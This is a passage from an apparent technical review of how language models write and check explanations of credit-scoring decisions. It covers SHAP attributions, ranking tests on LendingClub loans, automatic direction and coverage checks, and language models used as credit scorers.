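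In a survey of 66 people without data science training, respondents still found the stories convincing in 93.2% of cases. Another survey tested how well 68 people understood credit decisions. After reading a story, 83.8% picked the correct one-sentence summary of the decision, compared with 33.8% after seeing a SHAP chart. They also predicted the effect of changing two inputs more accurately (64.7% against 48.5%). This is good evidence that prose helps people read SHAP values. The surveys provide little evidence that the stories are true, because neither had readers look for mistakes, and a false claim about a house would not have lowered the scores.

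Martens and colleagues also generated stories from counterfactuals, but only for images. In one case, a classifier had labelled a lighthouse a missile, and it changed the label when the researchers blurred a cloud. GPT-4 explained that the cloud might look like the trail of a launch. The counterfactual shows that the cloud affected the label, but GPT-4 guessed at the reason. Similarly, a loan counterfactual might show that a smaller loan would have been approved, but not why.

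By 2024 researchers had started to use one language model to check another. In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write an explanation from feature names, values and SHAP contributions, and used a separate GPT-4o prompt to grade it. A system could then withhold any explanation with a low grade and show the ordinary SHAP chart instead. They tested this on house prices, school results, poisonous mushrooms and PDF malware, but not on credit.

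The study's most useful result for prompt writers is how examples of good texts affected accuracy and fluency, both scored from 0 to 4. Without examples, the writer scored 4.0 for accuracy but only 2.5 for fluency, which measured how well the text matched the style the user wanted. One handwritten example raised fluency to 3.6 but lowered accuracy to 3.3. Adding three more examples, which the software had generated and the grader had approved, raised accuracy to 3.8, though this result is a little circular because the same grader scored the new texts.

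An early version of the grader often missed a wrong direction when the values were right, so Zytek and colleagues added an instruction to check directions. The final version agreed with human judgement on 48 of 50 texts, but they had used the same 50 to adjust its prompt. The grader also gave one set of PDF explanations zero for accuracy, probably because they used phrases such as "the larger file size" and it had no average to check them against. This is another reason to put averages in the prompt.

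*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) makes the checker's output more specific. The evaluator extracts the rank, sign and value that a text gives for each input and lists the mismatches with the SHAP table. A critic then looks up the correct entries and sends corrections to the writer.

A lender may not need a language model for this job. In *White Box Finance* (2025), Azeez and Tontoye set out to compare GPT-4 texts based on SHAP values with explanations based on logical rules, for a model of loan defaults, but their abstract gives no results. The comparison is worth making because ordinary code can fill in a template such as "Your debt-to-income ratio of 35% raised your estimated risk", and it will never reverse the direction of an effect or invent a detail such as a house. A language model's prose has to be enough better than the template to justify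 the work of checking it.

### Copying a ranking

Geng and colleagues ran the most direct test of what language models do with and without attributions. They used 39,239 loans, each with 24 inputs, that the US lender LendingClub made between 2007 and 2011. About 14% of the borrowers had defaulted. They trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Neither model predicted default especially well. Their areas under the precision-recall curve were 0.27 and 0.38 respectively, compared with about 0.14 for guessing.

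The test sample contained 500 loans: 125 defaults that the scoring model had caught, 125 defaults it had missed, 125 good loans it had passed and 125 good loans it had wrongly flagged. Half of the sample was therefore the scoring model's mistakes, a far higher share than a lender would see in practice. GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all ran at a temperature of zero.

In the translator test, the prompt listed all 24 input names in order of importance, with an instruction to repeat them in exactly that order. The three models produced 3,000 lists in total, and only one contained a mistake. In that list, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Months" instead of "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years".

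This test is easy to pass. The prompt contained no signs or values, so no model could get the direction of an effect wrong, and the required output was a JSON list, so no model wrote a sentence. A one-line script would have scored 3,000 out of 3,000. The test does show that these models can reproduce a long list of exact names, which they need to do to explain it. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't reveal wrong directions or unsupported causal claims. For future work, they suggest a harder version in which the model sees the applicant's data next to a deliberately shuffled ranking. A model that restored a more sensible order would be relying on its own assumptions about credit.

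### Guessing the ranking

In the autonomous test, which supplied no ranking, the model had to name the four inputs that had mattered most. Geng and colleagues scored the answers with two measures. Overlap@K is the number of inputs that appear in both top-K lists, divided by K. Kendall's tau compares the order of the shared inputs, pair by pair:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

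Suppose the reference list is debt-to-income, delinquency, income and loan amount, and the language model answers delinquency, debt-to-income, loan amount and employment length. Three of the four names match, so Overlap@4 is 0.75. The three shared inputs form three pairs. Debt-to-income and delinquency both come before loan amount in each list, but the order of those two is reversed, so tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Tau ignores inputs that appear in only one list, so two lists that share just two inputs can have a perfect tau of 1.

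Picking four of the 24 inputs at random would match 4 × 4/24 = 0.67 inputs on average, for an Overlap@4 of 0.167. The table shows the average scores.

| Scoring model | Examples in prompt | GPT-4-turbo | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 0.199 | 0.064 | 0.067 |
| Logistic regression | Two | 0.515 | 0.415 | 0.182 |
| XGBoost | None | 0.214 | 0.233 | 0.102 |
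| XGBoost | Two | 0.383 | 0.321 | 0.204 |

Without examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored below chance on the logistic model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored below chance on both scoring models. The other three of the six scores were only slightly above chance. Two worked examples raised every score, but Gemini's 0.182 on the logistic model was still too close to chance to count as a success. GPT-4-turbo did best, with two examples on the logistic model, but it named all four correct inputs for only 13 of the 500 loans.

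The researchers also asked for rankings of all 24 inputs. Gemini never produced a complete one and often stopped after one or two names. Some of the other two models' scores are misleadingly high. For example, GPT-4-turbo had an Overlap@20 of 0.827 on the logistic model without examples, but random guessing would give 20/24, or 0.833. Kendall's tau did not exceed 0.4 in any setting.

### Is the reference ranking partly to blame?

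Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored below chance, which is about 0.167. It missed all four of the logistic model's top inputs for 76% of the loans, while random picks would do so for 46%. Claude must have consistently chosen inputs that the reference ranked low, so either its idea of credit risk or the reference was unusual.

There are good reasons to suspect the reference. Geng and colleagues measured the logistic model's attributions from zero instead of from the average, and they describe no step that centres the inputs beforehand. As an invented example, take a credit score with a weight of −0.01 per point, an applicant with a score of 680 and an average of 700. Compare it with one missed payment, with a weight of +0.7 and an average of 0.1:

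| Input | Weight × value | Weight × (value − average) |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score of 680 | −6.8 | +0.20 |
| One missed payment | +0.7 | +0.63 |

With raw values, the credit score seems to dominate the decision and help the applicant, but once the average is subtracted, the missed payment matters most and the credit score slightly hurts the applicant. Most of the −6.8 is the same for every applicant, so it can't explain why this one got a worse estimate than another. Raw values also give any input whose value is zero an attribution of zero, so a clean record can never count as a reason for a good score.

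The two examples in Geng and colleagues' prompts fit this suspicion. The borrower with the lowest estimated risk had FICO scores of 710 and 714, while the borrower with the highest had better scores, 745 and 749. Yet the "correct" answer for the low-risk borrower lists the two FICO scores as the second and third most important inputs, so an experienced loan officer would probably have failed this test too.

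It would also explain why the examples helped so much more with the logistic model. If the same few inputs rank near the top for many borrowers, a language model can pick up the pattern from two cases. Geng and colleagues explain the gap between the scoring models differently. They think XGBoost's rankings were closer to common ideas about credit because XGBoost predicted better, and that two examples were too few to show how the reasons for its predictions vary between borrowers. Both explanations could be partly right. The reference can't fully explain the low scores, because the XGBoost rankings came from SHAP, which does subtract an average, and the scores without examples were still close to chance. Rescoring the existing zero-shot answers against centred attributions would settle much of this without another call to a language model.

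Near-duplicate inputs probably also lowered the scores. The 24 inputs include both a loan grade and a sub-grade, and both a loan amount and a monthly payment. A language model that named the grade when the reference listed the sub-grade got no credit for a nearly correct answer.

### A more hopeful result, with a different yardstick

Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Explainers*, concluded that language models could explain other models about as well as established methods. The crucial difference in their set-up was that they showed GPT-4 how the scoring model behaved. They made small changes to a case and listed 16 of the altered versions with the scoring model's output for each. They also replaced the input names with letters, so GPT-4 had to rely on this evidence rather than on what it knew about lending.

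On a dataset of credit card defaults with a logistic scoring model, GPT-4 scored 0.646 when prompted to rate each input in turn, while SHAP scored 0.212. The measure was much like Overlap@K, averaged over the top one, two and three inputs. SHAP scored badly because it measures something different from the model's coefficients, which were the reference here, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 explains credit decisions better. A coefficient shows how much the output would change if an input changed, whereas a SHAP value shows how much an applicant's difference from the average contributed to the output. For someone with an exactly average debt-to-income ratio, the coefficient may be large while the SHAP value is zero.

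The two papers and SHAP give three different rankings as the correct order of features for the same logistic model: by coefficient, by coefficient times value, and by coefficient times the value's distance from the average. An applicant who asks why their estimate is worse than other people's needs the third ranking.

Kroeger and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a few cases with feature rankings from an existing method, and it imitated them well. This is fairly easy with a logistic model, because a ranking by coefficient is the same for every applicant and GPT-4 only had to repeat it.

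Their results don't contradict Geng and colleagues' low scores, because a language model can work out something about a scoring model from examples of its behaviour but does much worse from a single application. But a lender that can run its scoring model on 16 altered applications can also run it on thousands and compute SHAP values. Kroeger and colleagues found that GPT-4's explanations got worse with many more examples, whereas LIME's did not.

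### Newer models, writing full sentences

Van den Bulck and colleagues (November 2026) filled part of the gap left by the copying test. They trained a model on 1,000 German loan applications from the 1970s and had five language models each write explanations for 100 refused applicants, using a prompt much like the one above. A language model from a different provider then extracted what each explanation stated. Of 100 extractions checked by hand, drawn from all four of the study's datasets, 94 were fully correct.

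| Language model | Top three inputs mentioned | Values correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 93.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.7% | 98.9% | 84.0% |
| Mistral Large (2512) | 98.3% | 90.0% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.7% | 96.1% | 74.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.0% | 91.7% | 70.3% |

Every prompt gave the three inputs in the right order, but even the best model didn't always keep to it. GPT-4o mini put the applicant's current account first whatever its SHAP rank, apparently because of a prior assumption that the account matters most. The perfect scores for copying a list clearly don't carry over to prose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also got the direction of an input's effect wrong in 2% of cases, and GPT-4o mini did so in about 40%.

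This pattern is a problem for lenders that want to keep applicants' data on their own machines, because the small models they could run there made the most mistakes. Zytek and colleagues had found something similar when they replaced GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which matched the requested style well but scored 0.98 out of 4 for accuracy.

All five models in the table are older than the strongest ones available at the end of 2026, and the newer models may well keep the order and directions more reliably. Nobody seems to have repeated Geng and colleagues' autonomous test on them.

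## Checking the written explanation against the attributions

Even the best model in Van den Bulck and colleagues' test sometimes got a direction wrong, so a lender needs to catch mistakes before the applicant reads them. A lender that refuses thousands of people can't have someone compare every text with its attributions by hand. Pratama and Tseng propose three checks that software can run instead:

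1. Membership: every input that the text names must be among the drivers supplied in the prompt.
2. Direction: for each named input, the stated effect must match the sign of its attribution.
3. Coverage: the text must mention the driver with the largest attribution.

Suppose a language model writes this to the invented applicant: "Your estimated risk is high because you missed a payment, your income is limited and you recently changed jobs." Of these three reasons, only the missed payment is correct. The job change fails the membership check because the prompt listed only the debt-to-income ratio, the missed payment and income. Income fails the direction check because it lowered the estimate by 6.4 points. The text also fails the coverage check because it omits the debt-to-income ratio, which had the largest effect.

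If a text fails any check, Pratama and Tseng recommend discarding it and using a fixed template instead, which is exactly as accurate as the attributions.

Pratama and Tseng call the checks necessary but not sufficient. A text could pass all three and still contain a wrong figure or an invented reason for the missed payment. The coverage check is especially lenient, because a text that mentioned only the debt-to-income ratio would pass, although the missed payment mattered nearly as much. A lender could make the checks stricter by requiring the text to mention every supplied driver that raised the risk, and by also comparing values and order.

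### Extracting claims from prose

Pratama and Tseng write that the checks take microseconds and need no calls to a language model. That is true once a program has a list of the text's claims, but they don't explain how to get one. Searching for keywords isn't enough, because a program can find "income" and "risk" in "Your income did little to offset the risk" without working out that income slightly lowered the risk estimate.

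The usual solution comes from *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov et al., 2024). A second language model, the extractor, receives the text and the names of all the scoring model's inputs, but not the attributions. For each input the text mentions, it returns the rank, the direction and the value, if one is stated. Ordinary code then compares these with the SHAP table. The extractor can't copy the right answers because it never sees them, but it can still misread the text.

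To test GPT-4o as an extractor, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the SHAP values among the inputs and had GPT-4o write 60 faulty texts from them. The extraction method flagged all 60. It also flagged 8 of 60 texts that team members had written by hand, but seven of those eight contained real mistakes or wording too ambiguous to settle. The method therefore wrongly rejected only 1 of 53 good texts.

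The perfect score on the faulty texts is limited evidence of the check's accuracy, because shuffling four values usually makes several ranks and directions wrong at once, and finding any one of these errors was enough to flag the text. A single reversed direction would be harder to catch. Van den Bulck and colleagues' manual check of 100 extractions is better evidence. It found six errors by their extractor, Grok 4.20: three wrong values, one wrong direction, one wrong choice of the top three inputs and one missed probability.

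Misreading one direction in 100 texts is a low enough error rate for a filter. False alarms do little harm because the applicant gets the template instead, so a lender can reject every doubtful text.

### The applicant with a 94% risk

Pratama and Tseng applied their checks to one case from their own system. The applicant was a 34-year-old tenant who earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The lender's grade was B, the interest rate was 13.5%, and the applicant had no earlier default on file. The scoring model estimated a 94% risk of default.

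Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, wrote that the risk was high because of the applicant's "age, income, and home ownership status", and that the venture purpose increased it further. It was right about home ownership, since renting did raise the estimate. The rest went badly:

| Input | Attribution | Effect on estimated risk | Phi-2's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.3297 | Raised it | Not mentioned |
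| Venture purpose | −0.0720 | Lowered it | Raised it |
| Income | −0.0569 | Lowered it | Raised it |
| Age | −0.0092 | Lowered it | Raised it |

Leaving out the loan amount is probably the worst of these mistakes. The amount's attribution was nearly three times the next largest, and a loan equal to a full year's income is an obvious reason for concern. An applicant who read Phi-2's text would not learn that asking for a smaller loan might help.

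Phi-2 also wrote that the case resembled other high-risk cases, and it recommended monitoring the borrower's credit history. None of the three checks covers such statements. The prompt included requests for a comparison with typical patterns and for a recommendation, but no information about other borrowers, so Phi-2 could hardly make the comparison without inventing it. Removing those requests from the prompt would be easier than checking the answers.

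It is less clear whether the text failed the membership check. Pratama and Tseng write that it did, because age was not among the four drivers supplied. But their table lists six attributions, and its caption says the prompt supplied them. If Phi-2 received only four, then one of the six besides age was also missing, and they don't identify it. If it was income, Phi-2 made up a direction for income instead of reversing one. The prompt also included the applicant's full profile, so Phi-2 had the applicant's age either way. A lender should check the text against the list of drivers only, because anything a language model writes about the effect of a value supplied without an attribution is a guess.

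### How often directions are wrong, and why

Pratama and Tseng suggest running the checks on several hundred texts to find out how often this happens. Van den Bulck and colleagues' experiment gives an idea of what such a test might find. On the German loan applications, GPT-4.1 got 7% of directions wrong, Mistral Large 19% and Ministral 14B 32%. All three rates fall between those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini. Each text covers three inputs, so GPT-4.1 would get about 22 directions wrong in 100 texts, and at least 8 of the 100 applicants would read something false.

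An average can also hide differences in error rates between groups. GPT-4o mini tended to list the current account first for both men and women, but the account was less often the most important input for women. As a result, the model named the right top input for 90% of men but only 65% of women.

Pratama and Tseng think Phi-2 went wrong because its general assumptions about credit overrode the evidence: high income is good, venture lending is speculative and young borrowers are risky. This could explain the mistakes about the venture and perhaps age, but not the one about income. The assumption that high income is good would have led Phi-2 to write, correctly, that income lowered the risk.

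Van den Bulck and colleagues' results suggest a simpler explanation. A language model that is given the decision tends to present whatever facts it has as reasons for that decision. Across their four datasets, when a model got an input's direction wrong, 86% of the time it had presented a favourable input as a reason for the unfavourable outcome. The two small models did this with more than half of the favourable inputs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it with 3%. Phi-2's prompt began with the 94% estimate and a "high" risk label, and Phi-2 described every input it mentioned as raising the risk.

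A language model's general beliefs about credit can still affect its explanations. In the German data, three values sound bad but lowered the estimated risk: having no current account, having no known savings, and having a credit history labelled "critical". These values accounted for 43% of the cases on that dataset where an explanation gave the wrong direction. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time. A validator who can read only a few explanations should therefore pick applicants whose attributions are surprising.

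### Mortgages and the importance of good evidence

Zandi, Kostesku and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Credit Risk with Large Language Models*, ran a broader test on home loans from Freddie Mac, a US company that buys mortgages from lenders. They built three pipelines. The first was conventional and used an XGBoost scoring model with SHAP values. The second used a graph neural network, which learns from the connections between loans and the facts about each one. The GNNExplainer method then picked out the connections and inputs that mattered most to a prediction. The third pipeline combined both kinds of data.

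Three language models wrote the explanations. Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) and DeepSeek R1 (70 billion) had extra training for the task, while Gemini 2.5 was given a prompt without examples. Zandi and colleagues ran automatic checks on the texts from all three pipelines and asked credit professionals and other people to judge texts from the combined pipeline.

The written explanations reliably named the influential inputs but were less reliable about whether each input raised or lowered the assessed risk. This agrees with the results on the German loan applications. It is a problem for lenders because a refused applicant who is told the wrong direction may try to change the input the wrong way.

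Zandi and colleagues also found that the choice of pipeline explained more of the variation in how well the texts matched the evidence than the choice of language model did. One possible reason is that GNNExplainer's importance scores normally have no sign, so they don't show whether a connection raised or lowered the risk. A language model that receives only these scores can't reliably state the direction, however well it writes.

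This seems to conflict with Van den Bulck and colleagues' experiment, where every language model received the same kind of evidence but the share of correct directions still varied widely. However, Zandi and colleagues had trained their smallest model for the task, which probably narrowed the gap between models, and their pipelines differed greatly. Their finding is a good reason to improve the evidence first, but it doesn't mean that the choice of language model is unimportant.

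### How stable are the attributions?

The checks treat the attributions as correct. In Pratama and Tseng's system, there are several reasons to question that.

Across all applicants, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs, but they agreed on the order of only 20 of the 28 pairs those eight form (Kendall's tau = 0.43). Agreement this strong could easily arise by chance (p = 0.18). They shared only one of their top three inputs, and LIME's top input, owning a home, came eleventh in SHAP's ranking.

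Pratama and Tseng rescaled both sets of scores and averaged them, hoping that the quirks of each method would cancel out. But suppose home ownership scores 1.0 under LIME and 0.2 under SHAP, while another input scores 0.55 under both. The averages are 0.60 and 0.55, so home ownership ranks first despite its low SHAP score. They now think it would be better to combine the two lists without averaging scores, for example by keeping only the inputs that both methods select.

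It is also unclear how the combined attributions got their signs. The kind of rescaling described turns every score into a number between 0 and 1, and averaging such numbers can't produce a negative value like −0.0569. Since the direction check depends entirely on the sign, a lender would do better to use SHAP values for the whole scoring model and leave LIME out of the prompt.

A policy letter from SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, warns that such differences make it harder for consumers to contest a decision and for lenders to use explanations to find faults in their models.

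Pratama and Tseng also counted how often each input's attribution was positive or negative across 100 applicants. The more common sign appeared in 79% of cases for the loan's size relative to income, 76% for the loan grade, 59% for the loan amount, and 53% for income. They compare the income figure to a coin flip and warn that statements about the direction of income's effect are unreliable.

This conclusion doesn't follow. SHAP measures from the average, so if a model consistently treats higher income as safer, income will lower the risk for people who earn more than average and raise it for those who earn less. If about half of the applicants were in each group, one would expect a split near 50%. Phi-2 also didn't receive the other applicants' attributions, so the split can't have affected its output directly. It would be more useful to calculate the SHAP values for one applicant several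 times, each time with a different background sample of past loans. If income's sign changed between runs, the lender would have good reason not to print a direction for it.

Two of Pratama and Tseng's other results are more worrying. Changing the inputs by about 1% moved the model's estimate by 7.8 percentage points on average, and by almost 33 points in the worst case. They also sorted the explained applicants into five groups of similar cases and found that attributions varied widely within each group. Two nearly identical applicants could therefore get different reasons, and both explanations could pass every check.

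Another limitation is that the list includes only the top four drivers. On average, these made up 72.3% of an applicant's total attribution, ignoring signs, so even a perfect description of them would leave out more than a quarter of what moved the estimate. For a typical applicant, it took six inputs to reach 80%.

### When a true explanation misleads

Even stable attributions can mislead if one input stands in for others, as Pratama and Tseng think the loan grade does for the interest rate and earlier defaults. The grade's average SHAP value was 0.0768, compared with 0.0131 for the interest rate and 0.0020 for an earlier default on file. If a past default led to a borrower's bad grade, the written explanation would probably cite only the grade.

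That text would pass all three checks, while a better one that mentioned the default would fail the membership check, because the default would hardly ever be among the top four drivers. This matters most where a lender must state its main reasons for a refusal, since an applicant can't do much with the knowledge that they got a bad grade.

Pratama and Tseng's explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their logistic model received the same columns, including the grade, and still relied heavily on the interest rate and earlier defaults. They could test it by retraining the main model without the grade and checking whether the attribution for earlier defaults rises. If they are right, a lender that calculates its own grades could compute attributions for the grade as well. It could then tell the applicant that the grade raised the estimated risk, and that an earlier default was the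 main reason for the grade.

### Why ratings can't replace the checks

Many researchers evaluate explanations by asking a person or a language model to rate them. *GraphCredit* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that links borrowers by occupation, location and loan purpose. A language model then turns the SHAP values and the default rates of these groups into a report. According to the paper, the system's explanations scored 17.98% higher than explanations based on SHAP alone.

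GPT-4o rated the reports on 100 cases, with informativeness and causal reasoning each counting for 30% of the score and usefulness for the decision counting for 40%. The average score rose from 76.01 to 89.68 out of 100. The abstract also mentions human evaluation, but the section on the reports describes only GPT-4o's ratings.

None of the three criteria covers whether the report matches the attributions, so a report can score well while contradicting them. In Wang and colleagues' example of a low-risk borrower, the SHAP report identifies annual income as the main factor that raised the risk estimate. The GraphCredit report describes the same income, $100,000, as excellent and attributes the remaining risk mainly to occupation and renting. The GraphCredit report would fail the direction check on income, yet it scored 88 and the SHAP report scored 76.

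It makes sense that the GraphCredit report scored higher, because it contains more facts, connects them into a story and ends by recommending approval, which is what the criteria reward. Calling the income excellent also sounds much more sensible than saying that an income of $100,000 raises the risk. But a validator would want to know about the odd attribution, since it may mean that something is wrong with the model.

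Human raters also can't see a reversed direction unless they have the attributions. Their ratings depend on who they are, too. In Zandi and colleagues' study, credit professionals applied stricter standards of evidence than other people. Ratings are a reasonable way to find out whether readers understand a text and find it useful, but only after the text has passed the checks.

### Using a second language model as the checker

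An extractor only lists the claims in a text, and ordinary code checks whether they are right. *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a second language model for that check. This model is given both the text and the original attributions. It checks for mismatches, omissions, contradictions and unsupported causes, then accepts or rejects the text and gives a reason. If the text is rejected, the model that wrote it receives the reason and writes a new version.

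Mermigkis and colleagues tested three open models on five tasks, none of them about credit, and checked by hand which texts were faulty. They used different models as writer and checker because a model that reviews its own work may repeat its own mistakes and favour its own text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the best writer, with faults in 209 of 940 texts (22%). Qwen3-30b was the worst writer, with faults in 41% of its texts, but the best checker, judging 95.2% of gpt-oss-20b's texts correctly. DeepSeek-R1-14b accepted too many faulty texts to be useful as a checker.

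The 95.2% overstates how well Qwen3-30b catches faulty texts. Together with the reported F1 score, it implies that the model let through about 27 of the 209 faulty texts, or 13%. Checking would reduce the share of faulty texts among those accepted from 22% to just under 4%, but a lender sending out 10,000 accepted texts would still send several hundred faulty ones.

Extraction followed by fixed rules seems safer for checking directions and coverage. An auditor can compare the extracted claims with the text, and the check against the attributions doesn't depend on a language model, which might treat a surprising attribution as a mistake. A language model is more useful for spotting invented causes, such as a claim that the applicant missed a payment because of poor budgeting, since a list of ranks, signs and values can't record them.

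Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to detect bad assumptions with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds a piece of text. They rewrote 47 assumptions to make them less reasonable, and perplexity rose for 42. But He and Martens got uninformative results when they tried the method on full explanations. The method also has a more basic weakness, because a false claim about poor budgeting is ordinary English and could easily get a low perplexity.

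Checkers can also help repair texts. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens used their extraction method to check 100 texts by an older DeepSeek model, and it flagged 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote the flagged texts, told only which input was wrong and whether the error was in its rank, sign or value. After two rewrites, 3 were still wrong. With more detailed instructions on how to fix each error, 8 or 9 were still wrong.

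These figures probably make the texts look somewhat more accurate than they are. The same method guided the rewriting and measured its success, so a text counted as correct if the method missed its mistakes. The method also accepted a missing value as correct, so a writer could pass by leaving out a number. But some of the remaining errors may have been false alarms. He and Martens found that extractors sometimes misread good texts, and that having five different models vote on each reading improved the results for four of the five writers.

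In another test, adding a reviewer that suggested smoother wording made the order of the inputs less accurate on four of the five datasets with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A lender that polishes its explanations should therefore do so before the final check, and use the template for any text that still fails.

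## Comparing a language model's stated reasons with its measured attributions

The checks in the previous section compare a text with the attributions of a separate scoring model. A lender could instead ask a language model for both the risk estimate and the reasons, in which case the language model has no list of drivers to copy. Researchers can still measure which inputs moved its estimate by changing the inputs and asking again, and then check whether the stated reasons match.

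### From a table row to a probability and a reason

A language model reads text, so software first has to write out the applicant's row of the table, usually with one line per input. For the invented applicant, a prompt modelled on the one in AlMarri and colleagues' study of LendingClub loans would look like this:

```
Predict whether this loan will end up "Fully Paid" or
"Charged Off", using the details below.

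Debt-to-income ratio: 35
Missed payments: 1
Annual income: 68000

Reply in JSON with two fields:
"probability": your estimate, from 0 to 1, that the borrower
will repay in full
"explanation": a brief reason for the estimate
```

A lender charges off a loan when it gives up on collecting the debt. Because this prompt asks for the probability of repayment, a positive attribution means lower risk, whereas in the earlier examples it meant higher risk.

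The prompt contains no past loans or weights, so the model has to rely on what it learned about debt, income and default from its training text. It can connect the number 35 to that knowledge only through the words "debt-to-income ratio".

### How well language models assess credit

*Fairness of ChatGPT and the Role Of Explainable-Guided Prompts* (Deldjoo, 2023) was an early test of the idea. GPT-3.5-turbo classified German loan applicants as good or bad risks after seeing 20 labelled examples, while six classical models were trained on 800. The classical models had an average F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.65 for the GPT prompts, the best of which reached 0.73.

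Deldjoo is too generous in presenting this as a competitive result from 40 times less data. The best prompt included a list of important inputs that came from one of the classical models, so it benefited indirectly from the 800 examples. The F1 scores also make every method look better than it is. Deldjoo's figures imply that about 141 of the 200 test applicants were good risks, so approving all of them would have given an F1 score of 0.83. The best prompt classified 62% of applicants correctly, while approving everyone would have been right for about 70%. The prompt without a list of important inputs has the same scores as a row labelled "random", which means either that it did no better than guessing or that someone copied the wrong row. Deldjoo planned to add explanations later and tested none.

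*Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (Yang, 2026; written in June 2024) also used GPT-3.5, with a plain prompt and 10,000 LendingClub loans. GPT-3.5's AUC was 0.51, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.64 for XGBoost. More elaborate prompts raised GPT-3.5's AUC to as high as 0.63, but only after Yang added the classical model's predictions to them.

AlMarri and colleagues (October 2025) used about 396,000 LendingClub loans with 21 inputs each. They trained LightGBM, a boosted-tree model similar to XGBoost, on 80% of the loans and prompted three small open language models without examples. Two later studies tested stronger models. In *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction*, Nan, Wen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 300 LendingClub loans. In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, Datta and Prahallad (2026) gave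 twelve examples to Claude Sonnet 5 and asked it about 2,000 credit-card clients.

| Language model | Study | Its ROC-AUC | Best classical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Yang | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlMarri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AlMarri and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | AlMarri and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Nan and colleagues | 0.61–0.64 | None tested |
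| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nan and colleagues | 0.53–0.56 | None tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Datta and Prahallad | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The rows come from different samples, so they can't be used to rank the language models. But wherever researchers ran both kinds of model, the classical one did better. Larger models don't seem to have an obvious advantage. Extended thinking might have helped Claude, but Datta and Prahallad switched it off.

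Datta and Prahallad also tried Deldjoo's method of telling the model which inputs matter most, but it made no significant difference. Adding a random forest's probability to the prompt raised Claude's ROC-AUC to 0.78. This would create a new problem for a lender's explanations, because the most truthful reason for many estimates would be that they came from another model.

*Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) reports that medium-sized and larger language models given no examples did about as well as TabPFN-3 Plus, a model built for tables, did with 16 labelled cases. Most lenders have far more cases than that, so asking a language model makes more sense for a lender with almost no past loans to learn from.

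### Asking the same question 440 times

SHAP can treat a language model like any other scoring model, with a prompt as the input and the written probability as the output. It needs background borrowers to compare the applicant with, and AlMarri and colleagues used a clustering method to summarise their loans as five typical ones. The software then works as follows:

1. Put the inputs in a random order.
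2. Write a prompt that describes a background borrower and ask for the probability.
3. Replace one input with the applicant's value, ask again, and credit the change to that input.
4. Continue until the prompt describes the applicant.
5. Repeat with other orders and background borrowers, and average the results.

For the invented applicant, changing the debt-to-income ratio might lower the probability of repayment from 0.88 to 0.75. Adding the missed payment might then lower it to 0.60, and changing the income might raise it to 0.69. In this order, the three inputs would have attributions of −0.13, −0.15 and +0.09.

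With 21 inputs, one pass takes 22 prompts, one for the background borrower and one after each replacement. AlMarri and colleagues used four orders and five background borrowers, so each applicant took 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 calls to the language model. Their 250 applicants therefore took 110,000 calls per model. They also write that the software makes about two evaluations per input for each order, so the true figure may be nearly twice as high, at 4 × 42 × 5 = 840 calls per applicant. Yang paid $140 for 10,000 predictions in 2024, and at that price 440 calls would cost about $6 per applicant.

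With any scoring model, replacing inputs one at a time can produce impossible applications, such as a loan with grade A and sub-grade F3. The contradiction itself may change a language model's output, and SHAP would attribute that change to whichever input had just been replaced.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) avoids such contradictions within a group by replacing related inputs together as a block. Six blocks have only 64 possible combinations, so the software can try them all instead of sampling orders. The method was designed for boosted trees, but it would suit language models well because, with five background borrowers, it would take 320 calls, fewer than AlMarri and colleagues used. A lender can't get the same result by computing 21 attributions and adding them up within each block, because a block's Shapley value generally differs from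 the sum of its members' values.

Another option is to leave an input out of the prompt. Nan and colleagues warn against marking it as "unknown", since a language model may raise its risk estimate just because information is missing. *TabSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) deletes the whole line, including the input's name and value. On income and heart disease data, deleting the inputs with the highest scores reduced the model's confidence much faster than deleting inputs at random. But a language model might also raise its risk estimate when an application doesn't mention income. TabSHAP's scores also measure only how far the model's answer shifts, not in which direction, so they couldn't show an applicant whether an input helped or hurt.

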